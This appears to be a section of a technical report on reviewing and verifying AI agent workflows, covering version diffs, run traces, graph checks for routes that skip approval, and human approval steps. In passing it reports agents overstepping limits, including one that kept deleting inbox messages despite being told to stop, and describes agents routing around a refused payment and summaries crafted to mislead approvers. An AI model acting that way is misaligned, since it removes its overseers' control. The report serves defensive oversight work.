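The experiment supports showing versions side by side, but the participants had an easier job than most reviewers. They were checking their own edits, and the new program was supposed to behave exactly like the old one, so they could check it against the earlier diagram. When someone raises a limit from $50 to $500, the versions are meant to differ, and the reviewer has to decide whether the shop wants that change. The experiment also didn't include a text-based program for comparison, so it doesn't show whether Yestercode makes changes to a diagram as easy to check as changes to code.

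### What current builders provide

Several builders now document features that compare versions of a workflow node by node. FlowFuse, a company that sells tools for managing Node-RED, used to show changes by laying one faded canvas over another. According to FlowFuse's *snapshot diff viewer* (2026), users could see that something had changed "but not what or where". The new viewer lists every added, deleted or changed node, moves the canvas to each one in turn and shows its old and new settings. It compares code nodes line by line, so a programmer can review code that the diagram doesn't show.

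n8n's *Compare versions* describes two canvases, one above the other, with additions in green, modifications in orange and deletions in red. Clicking a modified node opens a comparison of its settings. The page doesn't explain whether n8n counts a moved node as modified. The feature requires a Business or Enterprise plan, and only owners and administrators can use it. A lawyer who wants to check a new refund limit would therefore need an administrator's rights or an administrator's help. In November 2026, n8n added a preview feature for Enterprise customers that lets administrators check each change on the canvas before moving selected workflows from one installation to another.

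Workato, which makes software for connecting business applications, also shows changes visually. Its *Using a recipe diff to compare recipe changes* lists moved steps, changed settings and skipped steps among the changes tracked. Users can send a planned release to up to five reviewers, but only one has to approve it, according to Workato's *Review and approve deployments*. UiPath's *Workflow Diff* compares two versions of a workflow file, including versions from a team's history in Git, which many programmers use to track changes.

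OpenAI's guide to Agent Builder described numbered snapshots of a workflow. Applications could call an older snapshot even after the author had published a newer one. The guide described no way to compare two snapshots.

Reviewers also need old versions to be kept long enough to check them. n8n keeps them for at least 24 hours on every plan, for five days on its Pro cloud plan and indefinitely only on Enterprise, according to n8n's *View change history*. If the shop is on the Pro plan and notices a wrong refund after a week, the version that issued it may be gone unless someone named it, because n8n doesn't automatically delete named versions. Changes to a workflow's general settings, including which second workflow runs after a failure, don't create a new version.

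None of these comparisons can show a change outside the saved workflow, such as a new refund policy document or an updated model.

### Laying a trace over the graph

To show a run on the canvas, the engine records the identifier of each node that runs, together with its input, its output and the exit it takes. The editor then finds the boxes with those identifiers and highlights them. Take the altered refund system and the customer with the torn coat. Its trace might contain:

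| Node | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Customer's message | Refund request, $15 |
| Look up order | Order number | $495 |
| Check amount | $15 | At most $50 |
| Refund | $495 | Paid |
| Reply | Confirmation of payment | Message sent |

The highlighted boxes form the usual route for a small refund, so the picture looks normal. The fault is visible in the values, since the system checked $15 but paid $495. A useful overlay therefore has to let the reviewer open each box and see its inputs and outputs.

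Some records leave those values out. n8n can send a record of each run to outside monitoring software, with the workflow's version and the number of items entering and leaving each node. For the coat refund, the record would probably show one item in and one out at each node. Enterprise administrators can also hide the data from real runs to protect customers' privacy. A reviewer then needs permission to reveal the data, and n8n logs each time someone reveals it.

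The version number matters because a trace matches only the workflow version that produced it. If someone has since deleted the *approval* step, the trace of an earlier large refund will include one that isn't on the current canvas.

A trace also shows only one of the routes a workflow allows. Suppose an employee rejects a large refund in 2 of every 1,000 messages, and someone has mistakenly connected the "rejects" exit to *refund*. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen traces has about an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of seeing no rejection. The reviewer could see the wrong connection on the canvas before any customer writes. The mismatched amounts, by contrast, aren't visible on the canvas but can show up in a single trace.

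An agent that chooses its own steps has no route drawn in advance, but software can draw a graph of its run afterwards. *Graphectory Viewer* describes a coding agent that writes a script to reproduce a bug, finds the cause, changes the code and runs the script again. The tool merges repeated actions into one box and keeps the details of each repetition in separate tabs. A line in such a graph means that one action followed another in that run. The next run may produce different lines, so the agent may be able to take routes that the graph doesn't show.

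### Stopping, inspecting and replaying a run

LangGraph Studio, which Hao and colleagues compared with FlowForge, lets developers examine a run in more detail. LangChain now calls it LangSmith Studio. It works with LangGraph's state, a record that passes from node to node. According to *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026), the state includes the user's input, intermediate results, route decisions and the number of retries. LangGraph can save copies of the state, called checkpoints, during a run.

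LangChain's *How to use Studio* explains how to pause a run before or after a chosen node, read the saved states and edit one of them. Editing creates a fork, a new run that starts from the changed state. To test a rare route in the refund system without waiting for a customer to take it, a reviewer could change the order amount in a finished $40 refund to $60 just before *check amount* and see whether the new run stops at *approval*.

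Replaying a run doesn't reproduce it exactly. According to LangChain's *Use time-travel*, LangGraph keeps the saved results from before the checkpoint but runs every later node again. The model may answer differently, and the nodes send their requests to outside services again. Replaying the refund run from just before *refund* could therefore pay the customer twice, unless the reviewer has connected a test account. To find out what happened the first time, the reviewer has to read the original trace.

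Subflows limit where a replay can start. By default, LangGraph gives reviewers no checkpoint to return to between the steps inside a subflow. If the shop has combined *check amount*, *approval* and *refund* into one box, the reviewer has to rerun all three unless a developer has turned on separate checkpoints for the subflow. LangGraph also lets developers mark a node as finished when it never ran. A forked run could therefore start after *approval* even if no employee had seen the refund, so a payment in that run doesn't prove that a customer could get the refund.

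Studio has a graph mode and a simpler chat mode. LangChain's *LangSmith Studio* recommends the graph mode for people who want details of the run, such as the nodes it passed through, and describes the chat mode as useful for business users. Business users who only use the chat can test how the agent responds to messages, but they can't check its routes in the graph.

### Workflows that a model writes

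A workflow is harder to review when nobody in the organization designed it. With n8n Assistant, released as a preview in July 2026, a user describes a goal, and a language model plans the workflow, builds it, runs it and fixes errors until it works. The result is an ordinary n8n canvas. The assistant asks for approval before it publishes anything, and n8n tells users to always review generated workflows before using them in production.

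A successful run is weak evidence that the workflow follows the shop's rules. If the assistant leaves out the approval step, the workflow still runs without crashing, and the test refund goes through faster.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MASFactory*, describe a system that asks for review during the design. The user describes a task, and a language model turns the description into a workflow in three stages:

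1. It chooses the agents and what each is responsible for.
2. It draws the connections between them.
3. It writes their prompts and assigns their tools.

After each stage, the user can ask for changes, and the model revises the design until the user accepts it. In the second and third stages, the user can also edit the design directly. In one example, a user wants three agents to draft a weekly report and a fourth to choose the best draft. When the workflow runs, the editor shows the messages and the state of each node on the same graph.

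People who review in stages don't have to judge everything at once, but the stages resemble the layers of agent logic, and the later ones are harder to check from a picture. A manager could approve sensible roles in the first stage and tidy lines in the second, then miss a prompt in the third that lets the model decide which refunds are small. MASFactory also allows hidden dependencies, because each node can read values from the graph that contains it and write new ones back. It can't resume an interrupted run from a saved intermediate state.

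Liu and colleagues tested how well the generated workflows perform, not how well people review them. They rebuilt ChatDev, a system in which several model-based agents write software together. The generated version solved 83.5% of the problems on one programming test, and the original solved 82.5%. On a harder test, the generated version solved 45.3% and the original 50.7%. Generating the workflow cost $0.26, while having a model write the code directly cost more than $3 and often produced workflows with logical flaws.

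The original ChatDev needed 1,511 lines of code to define its workflow, while a fully generated workflow needed 45. But a reviewer still has to check the roles, connections and prompts that the model added, which don't appear in those 45 lines.

In ordinary code review, the reviewer can ask the author why a line is there, but when a model builds a workflow from a description, the person who wrote the description may never have thought about that step. Suppose the shop's manager writes, "Pay small refunds automatically and ask an employee about the rest." The model has to choose a limit, whose amount to trust and what happens if the order doesn't exist. The manager should look for these choices in particular, because comparing the graph with the description can't show whether they are right. One way to find them is to write down the limit and the awkward cases before opening the canvas, since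 a complete-looking diagram may make the model's choices seem obvious.

Later edits raise the same problem if the model rebuilds the whole workflow each time. If the new nodes have new identifiers, a comparison will show everything as changed, even when the manager asked only for a higher limit. In May 2026, n8n changed how outside AI tools update its workflows, so that the tools alter only the nodes that need to change. The manager can then find those nodes in the comparison and check whether the model changed anything else.

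## What can be checked automatically on a workflow graph?

A workflow's file lists its nodes and edges, so a program can answer many questions that a reviewer would otherwise answer by tracing lines on the canvas. For example, it can find every route to a payment, even in a graph with 500 nodes.

### Deleting the approval step

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether every refund needs an employee's approval. A program can delete the *approval* node and its edges, then search for a route from the start to *refund*. Any route it finds skips approval. If it finds none, every route to *refund* in the full graph passes through *approval*, because the deletion removes only routes that use that node.

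*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can run this check on AI workflows. The paper also proves that the method is correct. The search starts at the first node and repeatedly adds the nodes it can reach in one more step until it finds no new ones. Its running time grows in proportion to the total number of nodes and edges.

In the refund system, deleting *approval* removes three of the nine edges. The search then proceeds as follows:

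1. From *message arrives*, it reaches *classify*.
2. From *classify*, it reaches *look up order* and *reply*.
3. From *look up order*, it reaches *check amount*.
4. From *check amount*, it reaches *refund*.

The program reports this route even though the shop intended it for small refunds and requires approval only above $50. The search ignores conditions, so it doesn't detect that only small amounts leave *check amount* by this exit.

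Checking that every path includes a person is stricter than checking that at least one does. In the study of public n8n workflows, Tang and colleagues labelled a workflow "human-gated" if at least one path from a model to an outside action passed through a human step. They followed each path for at most six steps. The refund system would get this label even though small refunds skip the employee. This method is reasonable for a survey of how people design workflows, but a safety check has to cover all paths of any length.

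### Splitting the refund node

The shop can make the check more useful by replacing *refund* with two nodes. *Small refund* uses an access key that the payment service limits to $50 per payment. *Large refund* has no cap, and its only incoming edge is the "accepts" exit of *approval*. The graph now has eight nodes and ten edges.

When the program deletes *approval*, it can no longer reach *large refund*. It can still reach *small refund*, but that node can't pay more than $50. The graph and the cap together now guarantee that no single payment above $50 goes out without an employee's approval, whatever the model writes and whichever amount *check amount* uses.

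In the split design, the same mistake would send the $495 payment for the customer with the torn coat to *small refund*, and the payment service would reject it. The customer would have to wait, but no money would leave without approval.

The guarantee holds only if the payment service enforces the cap, which the graph doesn't show. Someone has to confirm this, because a node named *small refund* with an unrestricted key would pass the same search. The guarantee also covers only single payments, not repeated ones.

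Deleting the whole *approval* node can miss a fault in its exits. If someone connects the "rejects" exit to *large refund*, every large refund still passes through *approval*, including those the employee rejected. To catch this, the program should delete only the "accepts" edge and search again. It will find no route to *large refund* in the correct design, but it will find the route through "rejects" in the faulty one.

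### Tools attached to a model

Suppose someone attaches an uncapped refund tool to *classify* so that the model can settle simple cases immediately. In n8n, the link between a model and its tool is separate from the execution edges. A search that follows only execution edges therefore still finds no path that bypasses *approval*, even though the model can now refund any amount as soon as a message arrives.

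We can fix this by treating the tool link as an edge from the model to the tool, and adding the tool to the list of actions that need approval. The search then reports the route *message arrives*, *classify*, *refund tool*. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with its analyser, APSIS, which counts a tool link as a possible next step. In Agentproof's model, only nodes of the "tool" type can carry tools, so the result depends on whether the software recognises *classify* as a tool node when it reads the workflow.

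### Workflows that get stuck

A simple route search treats each run as a single marker moving along the edges, so it can miss errors in workflows with parallel branches. Suppose the shop wants both an employee and a fraud specialist to approve each large refund. The author adds *fraud check* beside *approval*, and a node after them that waits for both answers, but mistakenly uses a branch that sends each request to only one of the two. The search finds a route to *large refund* through either node, but the waiting node never receives its second answer, so the run stops there forever in a deadlock.

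Petri nets, the diagrams with moving tokens from Moher's experiment, can represent this. Van der Aalst showed in *Verification of Workflow Nets* that standard Petri net techniques can verify a business procedure. A workflow net is a Petri net with one start and one end. Each case begins with a token at the start. A task can run when each of its inputs has a token. It removes those tokens and places one at each output.

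*Soundness of Workflow Nets* explains the standard test of correctness, called soundness. A workflow net is sound if it meets three conditions:

1. **Option to complete:** from every state that a case can reach, it can still reach the end.
2. **Proper completion:** when a token reaches the end, no tokens remain elsewhere.
3. **No dead tasks:** every task can run in at least one case.

The workflow with the fraud check violates the first condition because the case gets stuck, and the third because *large refund* can never run. The earlier LangGraph example, in which a customer received $480 while an employee was still deciding, violates the second condition because one token reached the end while another waited at *approval*.

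Van der Aalst argues in *Workflow Verification* that workflow software increases companies' need for such checks because it lets them change procedures often. But soundness only means that cases finish properly. The original refund system is sound, and it would still be sound if someone removed *approval* and paid every refund automatically.

Some features also make it impossible for a program to decide soundness in every case. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes one such feature, edges that can restore what an agent has already spent from a limited budget. These edges correspond to reset arcs in a Petri net. A program can still decide whether a net with reset arcs always stops, so *Bounded Loops* proves this weaker property, which does not guarantee that the workflow stops in the right place.

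### Checking values and the order of events

Model checking software explores every state that a system can reach, including the values of its variables, and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds one, it shows the steps that lead there.

In the 1990s, researchers applied model checking to part of the specification for TCAS II, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The specification was written in a notation similar to statecharts. If the refund system were a statechart in which customers could cancel at any time, a model checker could try every order of events. It might find that the shop still pays when a customer cancels just before the employee accepts. MathWorks sells a Simulink tool called Design Verifier, which tries to prove that a model obeys a rule or to find input signals that break it, though sometimes it can do neither. The main difficulty is the number of states,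 since even 20 yes/no values have more than a million combinations.

A checker that reads conditions can also approve the original seven-node refund system without splitting any node. The reviewer states a rule that must hold at *refund*, much as in Goldstine and von Neumann's assertion boxes: the payment is at most $50, or an employee has accepted it. The rule holds on the small-refund route because *check amount* has established that the order's amount is at most $50, and *refund* pays that amount. It holds on the other route because an employee has accepted the payment.

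Now suppose *check amount* uses the amount from the message. A solver can search for values that satisfy the condition but break the rule, and will find some, such as $15 in the message and $495 in the order. The conditions must be written in a language the solver can analyse, but the workflow's file already names both amounts.

Agentproof checks rules about the order of steps by tracking the state of a monitor along each route. For example, the monitor for the rule that the shop must reply after each refund before it pays another has three states: idle, waiting for a reply, and violated. The program searches pairs of a node and a monitor state, and the split refund system has at most 8 × 3 = 24 such pairs. If someone adds a retry edge from *small refund* back to itself, the program finds a route on which the shop pays twice without replying.

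### How well recent checkers work

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, including some with deliberate defects. Five had structural faults, such as a step with no way out, and the tool found all of them. Ten contained no human step, although some of these did low-risk work that may not have needed one. These figures show what the tool can detect, but not how common the faults are in practice. The structural checks were also fast, taking about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes.

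Agentproof's standard check for human approval only tests whether the graph contains a human step somewhere. Users have to select the route-deletion check separately. For LangGraph, the tool identifies human steps by looking for "human" in their names, so it would classify the shop's *approval* node as a model and raise a false alarm. It might also classify a model node called *humanise reply* as a human step and miss a route that no employee controls.

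In a larger test of APSIS, Chen, Li and colleagues collected 861 problem reports from 13 software packages for building agents and judged that 783 described faults in a workflow's logic. In one incident they cite, two agents passed work back and forth in a loop with no exit, and the run cost $47,000. A program can find that fault from the edges alone, but only about a quarter of the 783 were of this kind. The rest depended on what individual steps do, such as how they combine results. In an example from NVIDIA, several steps wrote summaries to the same list at once, with no rule for merging them, so one summary could overwrite another.

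The researchers then ran APSIS on 135 faulty workflows and the repaired version of each:

| Method | Faulty workflows flagged | Repaired workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checks built into the packages | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 80% | 54% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

Using only its structural patterns, APSIS found 50% of the faults. It also found 36 previously unknown faults in public projects, 33 of which the maintainers had fixed. In one project, the final version of the work went out without passing through the review step, which is the kind of mistake the route-deletion check looks for.

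These results come from faults that are visible in the workflow's structure or settings. The researchers excluded reports about poor model output, so the 84% doesn't apply to badly written prompts. They designed the patterns from 31 of the reports, and if some of those were also in the test, the results may be slightly too favourable. Half of the tested workflows were faulty. If only 5% of a company's workflows had such faults, the same error rates would make about two thirds of APSIS's warnings false alarms.

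In *Lean4Agent* (2026), the workflow's author states what must be true before and after each model step. The software then checks that every step's requirements are met before it runs. This check assumes that each model step can produce a result that meets its stated conditions. For the altered refund system, the author might state that *classify* returns the order's true amount. The workflow could then pass the check, and the shop could still pay $495 when the model picked out $15. The method helps find steps that don't fit together and makes the assumptions about the model explicit.

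### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that limits every checker of this kind. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can tell, for every possible code node in the refund system, whether the node would ever pay more than $50. Given any program, one can write a code node that runs it with payments blocked and then pays $60. The node makes the payment only if the program finishes. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

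The theorem only rules out a method that always gives an answer, is always right and works for every program, so a useful checker has to give up at least one of these. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, and a program can still decide whether a graph has a route around *approval*, since this is a question about a finite list of nodes and edges.

A cautious checker loses some accuracy because it assumes that a run can take every exit, including some that no run takes in practice. If it finds no dangerous route, none exists, provided the graph is complete. If it finds one, the alarm may be false, as with the small refunds. APSIS similarly treats an edge as unsafe when it can't work out where the edge leads. It still missed 16% of the faults in the test, because caution about edges doesn't help with a fault that matches none of its patterns.

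The other option is to restrict the language. If every loop has a fixed limit and every value has a limited range, a program can in principle try every case, although there may be too many to try in practice. AgentSPEX, the structured text language from Wang and colleagues, is partly restricted in this way. It has a small set of instructions for branches and loops, and its while loops have an iteration limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes formal verification possible, but they demonstrate it on only one small module, which extracts citations.

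A restricted graph can still contain nodes that run arbitrary code. Schmitt and colleagues' ProofCouncil, for example, uses finite graphs but lets users add nodes with their own Python code. A checker can list every route between the nodes, but Rice's theorem applies again to the Python code inside them.

### How to treat code nodes and agent nodes

A cautious checker has to assume that a node can do anything its access and surroundings allow. In the refund system, that means the following:

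| Node | What the checker should assume |
|---|---|
| Model with fixed exits | It can take any exit and return any value, including a wrong amount |
| Code node without outside access | It can return any value or never finish |
| Code node with a payment key | It can make any payment that the key allows |
| Code node that chooses the next step | It can jump to any node that the engine lets it name |
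| Agent | It can call any available tool, in any order, with any inputs |
| Subflow | It can do whatever the nodes inside it can do |

The checker can relax these assumptions when something outside a code node limits what the node can do. If the engine runs the node without access to the internet or to payment keys, the checker only has to consider the values the node returns. If the node can jump only to *reply* or *approval*, the graph needs edges from it only to those two nodes.

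The single-agent version of the refund system fails the check because an edge leads straight from the agent to the refund tool. The $50 rule in the prompt makes no difference, since the check can't rely on the model following it. The system would fail even if the model almost always followed the rule, because the graph can only show whether a violation is possible. Tests can measure how often violations happen.

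The shop could keep the agent and still pass the check by replacing the refund tool with a fixed sequence, as Camunda allows. If the sequence ended with the *approval* node and two refund nodes from the split design, deleting *approval* would leave no route to *large refund*, whatever the agent did. Any tools the agent fetched from an outside server would need separate limits, because the checker would have to treat them as possible ways to pay refunds.

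### The same checks on code

These methods use a list of nodes and edges, which a program can often extract from code, so they don't need a picture. Agentproof extracts the graph from four code-based packages, including LangGraph. APSIS reads four such packages and two visual builders, Flowise and Langflow, and applies the same patterns to all six. For example, a route to a node that doesn't exist is the same fault whether the author mistyped a name in Python or left a wrong identifier in a visual builder's file.

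APSIS's published rates correspond to these numbers of workflows:

| Source of the graph | Faults found | Repaired workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two visual builders | 32 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| Four code packages | 81 of 98 | 5 of 98 |

The analyser found about the same share of faults in both groups, 86% and 83%. It raised more false alarms for the visual builders, although the numbers are small. Drawing a workflow therefore gave the analyser no clear advantage over writing it in code.

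The structure does have to be explicit, though. CodeQL, a general tool for finding faults in program text, found only 7% of the same faults because it processed each workflow as a series of ordinary commands, while APSIS used the workflow structure. An extended version of CodeQL that read the graphs directly still found only 17%, because it lacked most of APSIS's information about how the steps behave.

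Extraction from code can also go wrong. In LangGraph, an extractor that relies on the developer's list of a node's destinations will miss any the developer left out. Agentproof's extractors found every node and edge in 27 small test cases, but Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that real programs are more varied. A visual builder has an advantage here because its users have to create nodes and edges before anything can run. Developers can get the same advantage in code by using a package that requires the graph in advance and keeping decisions about the next step out of ordinary functions.

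## Do approval steps put a person in control of what the agent does?

An approval step lets a person stop an action before it happens, but that person may not notice when something is wrong. A program can prove that every large refund passes through the *approval* step, but not that the employee reads the request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who had to approve each of an agent's actions allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

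An approval rule gives a person even less control if it is only a sentence in the prompt. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### How a run pauses and resumes

When a $480 request reaches *approval* in the refund system, the following happens:

1. The engine pauses the run and saves its data, including the customer's message and the order record.
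2. It sends an employee, the approver, a message with two buttons, Approve and Reject.
3. The approver clicks one of them, or the time limit expires.
4. The engine reloads the saved data and continues along the edge that matches the outcome.

n8n saves the data of a paused run in a database, according to n8n's *Wait*, so a run can wait for days. By then the data may be out of date. If a colleague refunds the same order by phone over the weekend, the saved record still shows it as unpaid on Monday, and the customer could receive the money twice. The author can prevent this by adding a second order lookup after *approval*.

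Some workflow authors build their own approval step from a link that resumes the run. n8n gives every run its own link and lets the workflow author decide whether to check who opens it. Without that check, anyone who has the link can resume the run. A chat program that opens links to show a preview might also resume it, and n8n has an option to ignore such requests.

The time limit creates a third outcome, which the refund system's diagram leaves out. n8n's *Production AI Playbook* explains that a run that times out continues with no approval data attached. If the next node tests whether the employee rejected the refund and sends everything else to *refund*, the shop pays every request that nobody answered. Elastic's *Wait for approval* describes a safer default, in which the step fails if nobody responds within 24 hours.

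An approval step can also apply to one of an agent's tools. According to n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, the run pauses when the agent tries to use the tool. If the approver accepts, the tool runs with the inputs the model chose. If the approver refuses, n8n cancels the call and tells the model, which then chooses what to do next. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. An agent might split a refused payment into smaller ones through a tool that doesn't require approval, so reviewers have to check what the agent's other tools can do.

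### A publishing workflow with three exits

Tang and colleagues describe a public n8n workflow that handles all three outcomes. Readers can copy it from Sarvia's template in *Production AI Playbook*. A user submits a text through a form and chooses either email or Slack, a workplace chat service, for the review. A model improves the text, and the workflow sends it to an approver through that channel.

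| Outcome | Where the run goes |
|---|---|
| The approver accepts | Publish the content |
| The approver rejects | Handle the rejection |
| Nobody answers in time | Escalate to a manager |

The node after the approval first checks whether there is an answer, then what the answer was. Someone reading the diagram can see that an unanswered request goes to a manager instead of being published, and that every route to publication passes through either the Slack or the email approval.

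The diagram doesn't show how long the workflow waits, who receives the request or what the message contains, because those are in the settings. n8n describes the escalation as an email to the manager. An author who copies the design still has to decide whether the manager can approve the text or only remind the approver.

Tang and colleagues conclude that model output should be treated as a draft and that workflows should require a person's approval before any external action. This is reasonable for publishing, where a mistake is public. For $12 refunds, the time employees spend on approvals may cost more than the occasional mistake.

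### What the approver needs to see

A message that says only "Approve refund?" gives the employee nothing to judge. To decide on the torn coat, the employee needs to know:

- the exact action, such as a payment of $495 to the customer's card
- the customer's original message and the order record
- any earlier refunds on the same order
- why the workflow is asking
- whether the shop could get the money back after a mistake

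n8n similarly advises authors to show the original input beside the model's output. It says approvers then decide faster and better, though it doesn't report a test.

In n8n, the workflow's author writes this message. For a guarded tool, the author can include the tool's name, taken from its label on the canvas, and the inputs the model chose. These may not be enough. If the model supplies only an order number and the tool looks up the price, the inputs won't include the $495.

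*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives examples of this problem from 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval request did not give users enough information. A request might show the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. An approver who sees only the label of a code node has the same difficulty.

The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that having a person in the loop helps only if that person can see into it independently. If a model misreads $495 as $15, its summary for the approver will probably repeat the mistake. Google DeepMind researchers also expect attacks that show approvers harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

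Sometimes a person needs to change an action rather than approve or reject it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, an example given in the *Singapore Consensus*, can hand control to a person so they can change the inputs or add information before the action. In the refund system, an employee could use this to refund the $480 coat but not the $15 delivery charge.

### How common approval steps are

Few of the public workflows that Tang and colleagues examined make a model wait for a person. They collected templates from n8n's public library that had at least one language-model component, then removed exact and near duplicates and any templates with fewer than two working nodes or no meaningful logic. This left 6,003 workflows with 142,181 nodes. Excluding the 37,438 notes and other nodes that do nothing during a run leaves 104,743, or about 17 per workflow.

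When the researchers counted only execution edges, not links to models and tools, 23.27% of the workflows were strictly linear chains. Another 22.32% branched and merged, 18.92% contained cycles, and 18.74% consisted of several separate parts. Most of the workflows therefore can't be read straight from start to finish, even though the average one is well below the 30 to 50 boxes at which Mendling's guidelines recommend dividing a diagram.

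To find approvals, the researchers labelled nodes that call a model, act on an outside service, apply ordinary logic or involve a person. Words such as "review" and "confirm" were not enough to count as human control, because they may only describe the task. A node had to be of a type made for approval or contain a phrase such as "wait for approval". A program then searched forward from each model for an external action, and gave the whole workflow the first label in this table that applied:

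| What the program found | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one route from a model to an action passes through a person | 167 | 2.78% |
| At least one route passes through automatic logic, and none through a person | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| A model connects directly to an action | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No route from a model to an action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model that the search could start from | 372 | 6.20% |

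The workflows in the last two rows had no detected action to approve. Even among the other 4,268, only 3.9% have a human step on at least one route.

The 167 probably include some workflows that, like the refund system, also have routes that skip the person.

On the other hand, the program could have missed some approvals. n8n's guide shows how to build them from ordinary Slack, Gmail and Microsoft Teams nodes set to wait for a response. If an author named such a node "Ask Maria" and used none of the listed phrases, the program might not recognise it. A workflow can also leave the decision to a person without an approval node. The email sorter in the study saves its replies as drafts, which someone has to send, but a program that treats Gmail as an outside service would probably record saving the draft as an automatic action.

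The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and concluded that the program had captured their routes correctly, but reported no error rates. A random sample of 200 would contain only five or six workflows with the human label. Even if the sample was random and the check found no missed approvals, the program could have missed them in up to about 1.5% of all workflows, at 95% confidence. That would raise the total from 2.8% to about 4.3%, so approvals would still be rare.

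These figures describe public templates, many of which may be tutorials or demonstrations. Companies may add approval steps when they adapt these templates for real customers, but the study can't show how often. It also doesn't measure how harmful the actions are. Many of the 1,592 workflows with a direct connection may do nothing riskier than save a summary to a spreadsheet.

### How often approvers catch mistakes

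Yan's experiment tested people similar to those that vendors hope will supervise agents. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, and these shares of the others:

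| Action beyond the task | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |
| All seven | 40.3% |

Excluding the call to the airport, which many people might welcome, the overall figure falls to 32.4%. The participants denied most of the unrequested actions, but a third of them let the agent permanently delete a file that nobody had asked it to delete. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

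Asking people to approve fewer actions did not obviously help. In a second group, of 44 people, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each decision, but they still approved those seven actions 46.1% of the time.

The remaining 35 people wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The share of unrequested actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided everything individually. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, but participants wrote only 16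 of them.

All three groups reported a high level of control, with no reliable difference between the group that wrote rules and the others.

The participants had none of their own money or files at stake, and some of the third group joined later without random assignment. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens over weeks of approvals. An employee might do better than these participants with training and a written refund policy, or worse when answering the two-hundredth request of the week.

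Approvers miss mistakes partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An approval step therefore encourages approval if Approve takes one click but Reject opens a form that asks for a reason.

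People can also check an agent's work carefully and still miss a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes how well people think they supervised an agent, what they did to check its work, and whether they fixed the planted defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study of this kind. The 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault.

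In the refund system, someone doing a general check might glance at the customer's name and the amount. To find the fault that appeared when *check amount* began using the customer's message, they would have to compare that message with the order. Professionals take shortcuts too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that one way they coped with agents' code was to treat test results as a guarantee that it was correct.

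### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them closely. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the agent developers Anthropic and Perplexity both call it a core weakness of approving actions one by one. Some users let the agent act without asking, since the alternative could be hundreds of requests in one session. They had done so in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). Those reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often an approval request prevented damage.

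More approval requests can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument with a model of a reviewer who tires. Suppose the shop receives 500 refund requests a day and 10 of them are wrong. In this invented example, employees notice 90% of the wrong requests when they have few to read and 50% when they have to read them all:

| Requests sent for approval | Wrong requests among them | Share noticed | Wrong refunds stopped |
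|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 riskiest | 8 | 90% | About 7 |
| All 500 | 10 | 50% | 5 |

The shop stops more wrong refunds when it asks a person to approve a tenth as many. This result depends on how well the shop picks out risky requests and how quickly the reviewer's attention falls. The paper's results also come from modelling, so the shop can't use them to find its own limit.

Its designers can't find that limit from the canvas either, because the canvas doesn't show how many messages take each route. The number of people needed can also differ between agents that seem equally good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

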